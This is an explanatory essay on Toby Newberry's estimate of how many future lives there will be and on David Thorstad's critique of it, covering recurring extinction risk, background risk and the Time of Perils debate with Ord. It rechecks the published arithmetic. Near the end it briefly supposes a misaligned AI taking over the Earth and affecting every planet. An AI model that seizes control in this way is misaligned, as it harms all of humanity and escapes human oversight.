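# How many future lives are at stake? Toby Newberry's estimate and David Thorstad's critique

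## Newberry's estimate of how many lives the future holds

*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) defines longtermism as, roughly, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermists consider it the main priority. Much of their attention goes to existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently ruins its prospects. Many of the models in this debate count only extinction.

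Extinction would kill everyone alive, but many longtermists think the larger loss would be all the people who would have lived later. This follows from the total view, which holds that an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, so additional happy lives count as a gain. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley add that something matters just as much whenever it happens.

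Nobody knows how many people will live in the future, so longtermists work with an expected number of lives. They multiply the lives in each possible future by its probability and add up the results. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a billion years at ten billion lives per century contributes 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) lives to the total, even if every other possible future contains no lives. Longtermists use this total to value reductions in extinction risk. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) calculate in *The case for strong longtermism* that if 10¹⁴ lives are to come, cutting the risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth a million lives.

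Toby Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021) estimates the number of future lives at about 10³⁰, compared with roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived. Newberry was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Another Oxford research centre, the Global Priorities Institute, published the report. The philosopher David Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) argues that longtermists overstate the value of preventing extinction by many orders of magnitude, partly because of their assumptions about the size of the future.

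### The method

For any given future, Newberry multiplies two things: how many centuries humanity lasts, and how many lives each century holds. A "life" means one human life or its moral equal, which leaves room for descendants who are no longer *Homo sapiens*. He sorts futures by the largest region that humanity ever fills: the Earth, the Solar System, the Milky Way, or the affectable universe, meaning everything that humanity could still influence. Readers supply their own credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) in each of the four, and the credences should add up to 1. The answer is then

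expected lives = Σ (credence × centuries × lives per century)

with the sum running over the four regions. Newberry set this up as a Monte Carlo model, the kind that draws random values for uncertain inputs many times over and averages the results.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the closest precedent for Newberry's estimate, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that the future could hold at least 10³⁵ biological lives, or 10⁵⁸ lives if minds can run on computers. He got the smaller figure by assuming that a tenth of the reachable stars have a planet that could hold a billion people for a billion years. For the larger figure, he divided the total computation that starlight could power, about 10⁸⁵ operations, by the roughly 10²⁷ operations that might be needed to emulate one human mind for a century. Newberry points out that these are lives that *could* exist. The figures are not expected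 numbers of lives, because they don't account for how probable those futures are.

### An Earth-bound future

To estimate how long humanity would last if only natural disasters threatened it, Newberry starts from work by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. They reasoned that if the natural risk of extinction were much above 1 in 87,000 per year, it would be surprising that humans have lasted this long. So 87,000 more years is a cautious guess. Other comparisons suggest a longer future. Mammal species last 1 to 10 million years, hominins about 970,000, and mass extinctions come only every 30 to 100 million years. Newberry settles on 1 million years, a figure he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord.

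Newberry assumes that the population stays at about 11 billion, the UN's projection for 2100. He thinks this is cautious because almost all published estimates of Earth's carrying capacity (the largest number of lives per century that a region's resources could support) are over 4 billion, and some are in the hundreds or thousands of billions. Ten thousand centuries with 11 billion lives each gives 1.1 × 10¹⁴ lives.

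That leaves out nuclear war, engineered pandemics and everything else people might do to themselves. Newberry reads the expert estimates as putting the chance of extinction in the next hundred years between 1 and 20%. He then argues that even this barely reduces the total. Man-made risk can at worst cut the expected lifespan from a million years to zero, while safety could extend it a thousandfold, to about a billion years, when the biosphere ends. A 20% chance of extinction this century lowers the expected lifespan by 200,000 years, but a 1% chance of lasting a billion years adds about 10 million. Someone would need to be extremely confident of extinction for the first effect to outweigh the second.

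I think this is the argument on which most of the report depends.

 It treats this century's danger as a hurdle that humanity clears once, though, and Thorstad objects that the risk comes back every century.

### Settling space

Newberry argues that no known law of physics rules out space settlement, so a credence of practically zero would be overconfident. His estimate doesn't require settlement to be likely. Comparisons with other mammals no longer help here, because no other species has left its planet. He instead assumes that humanity will last somewhere between 1 million years and the 5 billion years the Sun has left, with every lifespan in that range equally likely. He then uses the midpoint of 2.5 billion years, or 25 million centuries.

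The estimate bases population size on available energy. The Sun puts out about two billion times the power that sustains life on Earth, so multiplying 11 billion lives per century by two billion gives roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ lives per century. Multiplying that by the number of centuries gives 5 × 10²⁶ lives, which Newberry rounds to 10²⁷. Even a one-in-a-million chance of settling the Solar System gives 10²¹ expected lives, ten million times the Earth-bound total.

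Both inputs depend on assumptions that are easy to miss. Spreading probability evenly over durations of up to 5 billion years gives a Solar System settlement a 98% chance of lasting more than 100 million years. The population figure requires people to multiply until they use all the available sunlight, an assumption Thorstad also disputes.

Newberry uses the same method for the larger regions. For the Milky Way, the upper limit on duration is about 10 trillion years, when stars will all but stop forming. The midpoint is 5 trillion years, which he halves to allow for vacuum collapse, a hypothetical event in which space itself would become unstable. To get the galaxy's population, he multiplies the Solar System figure by the number of stars, at least 100 billion. For the affectable universe, he keeps the galaxy's timescale and multiplies its population by the number of galaxies humanity might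 reach, between the 80 or so in our Local Group and 20 billion.

### Digital persons

A digital person is a mind run on computers that matters morally as a human does. Newberry relies on surveys from the mid-2010s in which most machine-learning experts expected human-level AI eventually. He grants that such systems might not be persons, so he considers digital persons somewhat less likely than human-level AI, but still gives them a non-negligible probability.

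Newberry again starts from energy to estimate the number of digital persons. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so he assumes that a computer could run a mind on about the same power, and he allots 1% of the available sunlight to running such minds. On Earth, that supports about 140 trillion digital persons. One percent of the Sun's whole output is on the order of 10²⁴ watts, enough for about 10²³ digital persons. Multiplying by the number of stars in the Milky Way gives 10³⁴ for the galaxy, and multiplying that by the number of galaxies in the affectable universe gives 10⁴⁴.

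So digital life raises Earth's capacity about ten-thousandfold, almost entirely because of one guess about efficiency. Newberry calls the guess illustrative, and in his model readers can change both the efficiency and the share of resources that goes to digital persons.

### The Doomsday Argument

Some philosophers think a vast future is improbable, even if astronomy allows for one. Their reason is the Doomsday Argument, which Newberry credits to Brandon Carter. If everyone who will ever live were lined up in order of birth, it would be odd to find oneself in a tiny first fraction of the line. But if 10³⁰ people are still to come, everyone alive today is in the first 10⁻¹⁹ of it. These philosophers conclude that the future probably holds far fewer people.

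Newberry answers that the Doomsday argument is contentious and that a rival principle, the Self-Indication Assumption, cancels it. Under this assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly drawn from all *possible* observers. The fact that one exists at all then makes a future with a thousand times as many people a thousand times more probable. This exactly offsets the Doomsday argument, which makes the same future a thousand times less probable because one was born so early.

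He also notes that the argument implies an infinite expected number of people, given infinite time. If a person is equally likely to hold any place in the order of births, the chance that the final total exceeds *k* times the number born so far is 1/*k*. That chance shrinks so slowly as *k* rises that the expected number grows without limit. This reply is weaker than it sounds because it depends on infinite time. If the total is capped at 10⁵⁴ lives, the largest figure in Newberry's report, the expected number drops to about 10¹³, a tenth of his Earth-bound estimate.

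Finally, he argues that the Doomsday Argument gives only a starting probability for someone who knows nothing but their birth rank, and we also know a good deal about asteroids, stars and mammals. That is true, but the starting probability of a total above 10³⁰ is 10⁻¹⁹, and only very strong evidence could overcome that. The defence works best for readers who reject the Doomsday Argument outright.

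### Checking the sums

Newberry's summary table rounds everything to powers of ten. These are the main rows, as printed:

| Largest region filled | Centuries | Lives per century | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, digital | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, digital | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, digital | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |
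| Affectable universe | 10¹⁰ | 10³⁵ | 10⁴⁵ |
| Affectable universe, digital | 10¹⁰ | 10⁴⁴ | 10⁵⁴ |

Newberry's totals for Earth and the Solar System are correct apart from some rounding, but his biological total for the Milky Way is too low by a factor of 200,000. Multiplying 2 × 10¹⁹ lives per century by 10¹¹ stars gives 2 × 10³⁰, where he has 10²⁵. The same error carries over to the biological row for the affectable universe. It makes the future smaller, so it doesn't favor his case.

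However, the error in the biological figure for the Milky Way may have spread to Newberry's worked example. Digital persons outnumber biological ones by about 10⁴ to 1 in the Earth and Solar System rows, but by 10⁹ to 1 in the Milky Way rows, purely because the biological figure is wrong. Newberry uses the same number, 10⁹, as the efficiency of digital life in his worked example.

Newberry's estimate also has smaller inconsistencies, though they matter little next to totals that span forty powers of ten. The expected duration for the Milky Way is 2.5 trillion years in one passage and 50 trillion in another. The number of reachable galaxies is 4 billion in one place and 8 billion in another, though the midpoint of his stated range is 10 billion. The brain's power use is 20 watts in the text, but a footnote divides by 12.

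Newberry's worked example is harder to excuse, because the inputs he prints do not give the result he prints. He imagines an "extremely conservative reader" who gives settlement of the Solar System a credence of 1 in 10,000, gives anything larger a credence of zero, and expects a trillionth of humanity's resources to go to digital persons. Biological settlement of the Solar System then contributes 10⁻⁴ × 10²⁷ = 10²³ lives, digital persons add about 10²⁰, and the Earth adds 10¹⁴. The sum is about 10²³, but Newberry prints 10²⁸. Even certainty about settling the Solar System would yield only about 10²⁷ on these inputs. He links to an online version of the model, and ranges there that he doesn't print might explain some of the gap.

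Newberry's headline estimate of 10³⁰ equals the row for digital persons in the Solar System, but he gives no set of credences that produces it. It is also an odd expected value, because the largest scenario with non-negligible credence dominates the total. A credence of one in a million in the biological Milky Way row contributes 10³⁰ by itself. A reader would need a credence below 10⁻²⁴ in the last row to keep it from pushing the total above 10³⁰, but Newberry himself calls it unduly sceptical to treat travel between galaxies as close to impossible.

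Newberry calls his report a working draft that "likely contains errors", and he describes the 10³⁰ figure as less robust than the Earth-bound one. It seems best to treat 10³⁰ as an illustration and put more weight on 10¹⁴, which anyone can reproduce.

### From lives to dollars

Before Newberry's report came out, Greaves and MacAskill assumed in an early draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that at least 10¹⁵ people were still to come, based on a 1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years at ten billion people per century. In the 2021 version, they adopted six of Newberry's rows, covering biological and digital life for the Earth, the Solar System and the Milky Way, including the faulty 10²⁵. They republished the paper in 2025 as a chapter of a volume edited by Greaves, Thorstad and others.

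Their main estimate is 10²⁴ rather than 10³⁰. They regard it as the minimum on any reasonable view, and the Milky Way error does not affect it. They also worried about a case that rests only on tiny credences in speculative scenarios, so they repeated their calculations with two lower estimates. The low estimate, 10¹⁸, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion credence in biological settlement of the Solar System and zero credence in anything larger. The restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, counts only lives in a future confined to Earth.

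An estimate of the number of future lives can be used to calculate the cost-effectiveness of detecting asteroids. The other inputs come largely from a companion report, Newberry's *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (2021). The chance that an asteroid at least 10 km wide hits the Earth in a century is about 1 in 1.5 million. If such an impact has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and advance warning removes 5% of that danger, then detection reduces extinction risk by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which tracked such asteroids, had cost $71 million by 2012, so each $100 reduced the risk by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. With 10²⁴ future lives at stake, each $100 therefore saved an expected 500 million lives.

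Greaves and MacAskill make similar calculations for other kinds of spending. For comparison, they estimate that malaria bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

| Lives saved per $100 | If 10²⁴ lives are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard Survey | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
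| Making advanced AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the two larger totals, everything in the table is more cost-effective than bednets. On the Earth-bound total of 10¹⁴ lives, pandemic spending falls slightly short and would match bednets if the future held about a quarter more lives, while the search for the remaining asteroids would need a future with roughly 800 times as many. The Spaceguard Survey is twice as cost-effective as bednets, but that money is already spent. Only AI spending is well ahead of bednets, and that result depends on the authors' judgement that there is at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse, and that $1 billion would avert 1% of that danger. They say there is no hard quantitative evidence on this.

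Newberry's figures per life differ because he uses a later and higher estimate of the asteroid programme's cost, $600 million. The cost is $18,000 per life if humanity stays on Earth, and a dollar saves around 500 million lives if he uses the Solar System total. For the remaining asteroids, he gives a cost of just under $1,800 per life if humanity stays on Earth, but this leaves out both the 1% chance of extinction and the 5% chance of averting it. Including both raises the cost to about $3.6 million per life, close to what Greaves and MacAskill's 0.00003 lives per $100 implies.

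Thorstad opens his critique with another cost per life saved. He says Greaves and MacAskill estimate that early asteroid detection cost just 14 cents per life, but their asteroid calculation doesn't contain that figure. It appears to come from dividing $71 million by 500 million lives. In their main estimate, however, each $100 saves 500 million lives, which implies about 0.00002 cents per life. The closest match is their low estimate, 20 cents per life. If this is a mistake, it makes the claim Thorstad attacks look more modest than it is. Even if asteroid detection costs 20 cents per life saved, bednets cost 20,000 times as much.

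## Thorstad's objection that extinction risk recurs every century

Thorstad disputes the arithmetic behind figures like these. He accepts the total view, judges actions by their expected consequences, and counts only extinction in his models because many of the estimates he criticises do the same. Other critics of longtermism often object on moral grounds. Some deny that creating happy people is good, and others reject basing decisions on a tiny chance of a huge payoff. Thorstad thinks that many of these moral objections are hard to defend when the price is 14 cents per life, and would be stronger if the true price were much higher.

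Thorstad first published his critique in a series of blog posts starting in May 2023. A working paper followed in July 2023, and the journal *Ethics* published the final version, *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, in October 2024. He argues that longtermists omit some of the most important parameters from their models. Two of his three objections concern risk, and the third concerns population size.

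### Surviving ten million centuries

Thorstad's first example comes from Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Bostrom imagines a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, which comes to 10¹⁶ lives. He multiplies this by 10⁻⁸, a millionth of one percentage point, and concludes that cutting existential risk by that much is worth at least 100 million lives.

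The multiplication works if the cut makes humanity 10⁻⁸ more likely to get through the whole billion years. That is a cut in cumulative risk, the chance of extinction at some point in a long run of centuries. But people today mostly influence the per-century risk, the chance of extinction within one given century, and only for centuries close to their own. If the per-century risk is always r, the cumulative risk over N centuries is

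1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

A billion years is 10 million centuries. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, r, the extinction risk per century, can't exceed about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, or roughly 1 in 540,000. (The working paper gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, which corresponds to a survival chance of 10⁻⁷, but the error doesn't affect the argument.) Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15 to 20%, so it would have to fall about 100,000-fold and then stay that low for 10 million centuries.

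On his blog, Thorstad grants that Bostrom's claim isn't strictly false, but he calls it "badly misleading" because a cut in risk that sounds negligible is actually enormous. No single generation could achieve it, either. Suppose humanity aims for a risk of one in a million per century, and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten. About 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it. Each would make sacrifices mainly for people not yet born, and none could punish its successors for doing less.

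All of this assumes that r is the same in every century. Someone who believes that r is one in a million gives humanity about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting the billion years, and a tiny further cut in r would be enough to raise that chance by 10⁻⁸. So Thorstad's point works against people who think the present danger is high and will persist, but it doesn't show that Bostrom's cut is large on every view of the future.

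### What one century's safety is worth

Thorstad's second objection is about background risk, the extinction risk that remains from causes an intervention does not reduce. Stopping an asteroid saves fewer future lives if a pandemic is likely to kill everyone a few centuries later.

How much less? Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, answers with a simple model that he credits to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human existence has the same value, and every century carries the same risk r. Let E be the expected number of further centuries. With probability 1 − r humanity survives the next century, which adds one century and leaves it facing the same prospects as before. So

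E = (1 − r)(1 + E), which gives E = (1 − r)/r

If the extinction risk is 20% per century, humanity can expect to survive 4 more centuries. At 1% it can expect 99, and at 0.1% it can expect 999.

Now suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival is worth 1 + E centuries, which equals 1/r. Multiplying the two gives

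f × r × 1/r = f

The value of a given proportional cut in this century's risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut lowers the chance of extinction by more, but there is less future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one century. At 10 billion lives per century, removing a trillionth of the risk saves a hundredth of a life. In his later *High risk, low reward*, written for the journal *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty may well do more good than that.

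Uncertainty about r doesn't help the longtermist here, because a proportional cut in risk is worth f whatever the value of r, and so is worth f on average. This holds even though a small chance of a very low r can make the expected future much longer.

The result changes if the risk falls by an absolute amount f, which is worth f/r centuries when the risk per century is r. With a billion people per century and a 20% risk, Bostrom's cut of 10⁻⁸, made in this century alone, saves 50 lives instead of 100 million. At a 1% risk, it saves 1,000.

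Thorstad also tests whether the conclusion holds under more generous assumptions. If people could eliminate all risk for the next ten centuries, they would gain only ten centuries. If they could permanently cut a 20% risk per century by a tenth, to 18%, they would gain five-ninths of a century. A permanent 90% cut would gain 45 centuries, which is a lot but far below the millions of centuries in longtermist estimates.

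Letting the value of each century grow makes more difference. Here is what a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth, measured in centuries like the present one:

| How value grows | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| With the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| With the cube of time | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

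Steady expansion through space in every direction would produce roughly cubic growth. Thorstad doubts that this will happen, but the bottom row matters because constant risk caps the value of cutting risk at the value of one century only if later centuries are no better than this one. If value grows quickly, a constant risk of 0.2% is compatible with the very large numbers that longtermists want, but a constant risk of 20% isn't.

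### Biosecurity, recalculated

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimated the cost of saving a year of life by preventing extinction from disease. They put the price of bringing the world's health systems up to international standards, and keeping them there for a century, at about $250 billion. They assumed that this would cut the extinction risk from biological threats by just 1%, because anyone trying to kill everybody would probably design a pathogen to beat medical countermeasures. Extinction would cost 10¹⁶ life-years, equivalent to 10 billion people living for a million years. The cost per life-year is then

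cost ÷ (chance of biological extinction this century × life-years lost × share of the risk removed)

They estimated the chance of extinction with three models. Model 1 uses an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference, where the median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were 0.05% from a natural pandemic and 2% from an engineered one. For Model 2, they started from a risk assessment of laboratory work on dangerous pathogens and assumed that one in 10,000 of the resulting pandemics would end humanity. For Model 3, they extrapolated from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks.

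Thorstad keeps their inputs but adds the other dangers. He splits the per-century risk r into a biological part b and everything else. Cutting b by 1% in this century alone is an absolute cut of 0.01b, so it is worth 0.01b/r centuries, each containing 10¹² life-years. Cutting b by 1% in every century is worth about 0.01b/r². These are the costs per life-year he prints:

| | Original estimate | r = 20%, every century | r = 20%, this century only | r = 1%, this century only |
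|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | $0.125–5 | $50–200 | $250–1,000 | $13–50 |
| Model 2 | $31–1,600 | $12,500–625,000 | $60,000–3.1 million | $3,000–150,000 |
| Model 3 | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 | $35,000–100,000 | $1,800–5,000 |

Thorstad uses a benchmark of about $100 per life-year for the best global health charities, based on figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell. Most of the original estimates put the cost of biosecurity well below this. If the risk is 20% and biosecurity reduces it only in this century, the cost is above the benchmark on all of the estimates.

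The Model 1 row contains two mistakes. Thorstad copies the lower extinction estimate as 0.005 when Millett and Snyder-Beattie have 0.0005, so the upper costs should be $2,000, $10,000 and $500. The $13 figure is also impossible, because it requires a 2% biological risk in a century whose total risk is 1%. On this model, a 1% cut in one century's biological risk can't be worth more than 1% of a century, so $250 billion can't buy life-years for less than $25 each. The first mistake works against Thorstad's own argument, since correcting it makes biosecurity look worse.

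The original estimate's $250 billion buys one century of protection, and its formula uses one century's risk, so Thorstad isn't quite right to describe it as assuming a cut in every century. The estimate leaves out any later danger, treating a humanity that survives this century as certain to last a million years. Its future is therefore 10,000 centuries long, whereas Thorstad's has an expected length of five centuries at a 20% risk, counting the present one. This raises the cost 2,000-fold, from $0.125 to $250 at the low end of Model 1. The two objections are equivalent here, and the "this century only" columns are the ones to compare with the original.

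Model 1 also seems the fairest test, because the people at the 2008 conference gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction from all causes. With their estimates of 2% for engineered pandemics and 19% overall, a life-year costs about $240. Models 2 and 3 fit less naturally with a total risk of 20%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call them conservative and say they omit the main source of future danger, technology that lets many more people build advanced bioweapons. Someone who thinks total risk is 20% has probably already taken that technology into account.

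At $240 per life-year, biosecurity goes from 800 times more cost-effective than the benchmark to somewhat less than half as cost-effective. Changing another guess in the estimate could close that gap. If the spending removed 2.4% of the risk instead of 1%, biosecurity would match the benchmark. Thorstad's correction undermines the claim that biosecurity does far more good than global health, but governments would still have plenty of reason to fund it at $240 per life-year, since rich countries typically consider anything under $100,000 per year of healthy life a reasonable purchase.

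### Newberry's totals under constant risk

The same model shrinks the estimates that Greaves and MacAskill took from Newberry. Thorstad multiplies the number of lives per century by the expected number of further centuries:

| Largest region filled | Original total | r = 20% | r = 1% | r = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 10¹³ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 10²¹ | 10²² |
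| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ |

Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives drop to 4 billion, about half the number of people alive now.

At a 20% risk of extinction per century, the Earth-bound total of future lives falls by a factor of 2,500. Dividing Greaves and MacAskill's Earth-bound results by the same factor makes asteroid detection and pandemic prevention thousands of times less cost-effective than bednets. AI safety spending would save about 0.04 lives per $100 instead of 100, which is still slightly more than the 0.025 they give for bednets.

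The Milky Way total stays vast under this objection only because Thorstad treats the galaxy as full from the start. He makes this simplification deliberately because it favours longtermists. The galaxy is roughly 100,000 light-years across, so filling it would take on the order of 1,000 centuries even at nearly the speed of light. At a 20% risk per century, the chance of surviving that long is about 10⁻⁹⁷. Multiplied by that chance, the lives in a full galaxy add essentially nothing to the expected total.

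At a lower constant risk of 1% per century, though, humanity has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000 centuries. If the galaxy were full by then, it would still contribute around 4 × 10²² expected lives.

The Solar System is a harder case for Thorstad, because filling it might take much less time. If it took ten centuries, humanity would have an 11% chance of getting that far even at a 20% risk per century, and the expected total would be about 4 × 10¹⁸ lives. A one-in-a-thousand credence in such rapid settlement would still contribute 4 × 10¹⁵ expected lives, more than the Earth-bound estimate without any risk. If filling the Solar System took a hundred centuries instead, the total would fall to about 8 billion. Recurring risk therefore brings these numbers down only if humanity also won't multiply to fill the Solar System within the next few thousand years.

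### Why higher risk estimates weaken the case

On the constant-risk model, a higher background risk makes it less valuable to reduce this century's risk by a given amount, because there is less future to protect. Removing a tenth of a percentage point from this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century if the total risk is 1%, but only a two-hundredth of a century if it is 20%. People who want more work on existential risk usually stress how high the risk is, and sceptics reply that the danger is exaggerated, so on this model both are weakening their own case.

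Ord had already made the point in *The Precipice* (2020), which Thorstad cites for the simple model. Ord also put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six in that book.

The effect depends on which risk goes up. In the biosecurity formula, the value of a cut is proportional to b/r, the biological share of the total risk. A higher estimate of AI risk therefore lowers the value of biosecurity spending, while a higher estimate of the risk from engineered pandemics raises it. Thorstad adds that a low risk may be harder to reduce, which the formulas don't include. Cutting a risk from 20% to 19% could cost far less than cutting one from 1% to zero.

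Thorstad concludes that people who believe the risk is high today have only one clearly viable way to defend astronomical values, which is to argue that the risk will soon fall by many orders of magnitude and stay low.

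## The reply that risk may fall, and how much it restores

Philosophers call this claim the Time of Perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Thorstad thinks the evidence for it is weak. Toby Ord replied that longtermists only have to show that there is a modest chance it is true.

### Ord's comments

Ord commented on Thorstad's working paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023. He agreed that lasting a billion years requires an extinction risk of about one in a billion per year. But he argued that Bostrom's intervention only has to help humanity survive the present danger, because the risk can later fall that far for other reasons. He noted that some lineages have faced risks this low, since the nautilus has been around for 500 million years. He thought Bostrom's calculation would work even if the chance of such a fall were one in a million, and his own best guess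 was much higher.

The nautilus shows that such low risks occur in nature, but it is one of the longest survivors among a huge number of lineages, and it can't build weapons. Ord's one-in-a-million figure is also too low for the example he was defending. Multiplying Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives by one in a million leaves 10¹⁰, so a 10⁻⁸ cut in risk would save 100 lives, on top of the 50 it saves if the risk stays at 20% per century. Bostrom estimated that it would save 100 million. To get near that number on Earth alone, someone would have to be fairly confident that the risk will fall.

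Ord thought the objection about background risk was much the same as the first. He conceded that if the risk stays high, the benefit of avoiding near-term extinction drops from "overwhelming" to "large". But he still thought it reasonable for Millett and Snyder-Beattie to assume that humanity would last a million years, the lifespan of a typical species. A 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would alone add 1.25 million years to the expected lifespan. He said it would be more contentious to assume that risk stays high. Someone in the thread asked why, and called this the main point of disagreement.

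Ord also disliked the word "mistakes". Thorstad's title alludes to Derek Parfit's "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", which criticized the arithmetic in common-sense morality. Thorstad accepts the longtermists' moral arithmetic but disputes their assumptions about risk and population. Ord found his replacement assumptions more misleading than the originals. Ord's objection to the label is reasonable, since a constant 20% risk is an assumption too. But leaving out later risk is also an assumption, and it can change the answer by a factor of thousands. Ord welcomed Thorstad's work for drawing attention to such assumptions.

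### Averaging over possible risks

Ord's reply relies on averaging over possible futures. Suppose the Earth holds 10¹⁰ lives per century. Someone is 90% confident that the extinction risk is 20% in every century, and gives the other 10% to a risk of 0.01%. The first case offers four more centuries, or 4 × 10¹⁰ lives, and the second about 10,000 centuries, or 10¹⁴ lives. The expected number of lives is

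0.9 × 4 × 10¹⁰ + 0.1 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 10¹³

The second case accounts for 99.6% of this, even though the person thinks it is unlikely. Averaging the risks first would hide that, because the average risk is 18%, and at a constant 18% humanity could expect fewer than five more centuries.

| Belief about the risk per century | Expected future lives |
|---|---|
| Certainly 20% forever | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10% credence in 0.01% from now on | 10¹³ |
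| 10% credence in 0.01% after three centuries at 20% | 5 × 10¹² |
| One-in-a-million credence in 0.01% from now on | 4 × 10¹⁰ |

Three dangerous centuries only halve the total, because humanity has a 51% chance of surviving them (0.8³). A one-in-a-million credence in the safe case adds 10⁸ lives, too few to change the rounded total. With these numbers, the safe case stops dominating once its credence falls below about 1 in 2,500. If the later risk were one in ten million per century, the level Ord has in mind, a one-in-a-million credence would more than double the total.

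However, a longer expected future doesn't by itself make it more valuable to cut today's risk. Under constant risk, halving this century's risk is worth half a century's lives however high the risk is, so in the second row of the table it is worth 5 × 10⁹ lives. In the third row the expected future is only half as long, but halving this century's risk is worth about 6 × 10¹¹ lives, nearly 130 times as much, because risk is high now and low later.

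Thorstad's own formula in *High risk, low reward* makes this precise. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and then drops for good. Let S be the number of centuries humanity could expect after the drop. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

f × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S

centuries. The first term is always less than one century, so an astronomical value has to come from the second. Here is what a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth, measured in centuries like the present one:

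| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(Thorstad's text attaches the figure of 160 to a later risk of 0.1%, but his table and formula both require 0.01%.)

Thorstad compares this to a person who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend and so has strong reason to spend heavily on surviving it. If the danger instead lasted a year, the person would almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

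### Why would the risk fall?

People who think the risk is high usually attribute it to new technology. Thorstad argues that by the same reasoning, later centuries should be more dangerous, because technology will keep advancing. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by becoming more united. Thorstad replies that many countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting the world would give each of them at most 20 times as many people to protect, and at most 20 times as much reason to reduce the risk. Longtermists need the risk to fall by much more than a factor of 20.

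He considers the argument from economic growth one of the best for the hypothesis. In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, society divides its workers and research between consumer goods and safety. Risk rises with consumption and falls with the output of the safety sector. As people get richer, extra consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose by dying, so a society that allocates its resources optimally shifts them towards safety. Under certain conditions, this drives the risk towards zero fast enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years.

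Thorstad objects that the most feared dangers, engineered pandemics and misaligned AI, come from technology rather than consumption. In Aschenbrenner's model, technology makes the safety sector productive, so his proofs may not hold if technology also causes the risk. Safety research can be dangerous too, since a device that steers asteroids away from the Earth could also steer them towards it. Real societies will probably spend less on safety than is optimal, because each country would rather let others pay.

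Space settlement would mainly protect people from natural disasters, and Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all risks combined. Thorstad doubts that a few Martian colonists could hold out against an AI that had taken over the Earth. The distances between stars would give more protection, but humanity won't have settled many star systems for millennia, and the reply needs the dangerous period to be short. *Space settlement and the time of perils* (Rendall 2024) quotes Ord's own warning that an unaligned AI that affects one planet will probably affect them all. David Mathers, another participant in the forum debate, is more hopeful and suggests a risk below 1 in 100,000 per century once there are about 60 colonies with plans to expand.

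That leaves AI, which *High risk, low reward* sets aside. An AI that doesn't destroy humanity might become capable enough to prevent every later catastrophe. In an October 2025 interview for Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad said that people who credit AI with such powers need to explain where the powers come from. He thinks they end up relying on a singularity, meaning runaway growth in machine intelligence, and he rejects the arguments for one. He also said he thinks existential risk today is much lower than longtermists believe. His bleak figures follow from their estimates, and he doesn't expect such a short future himself.

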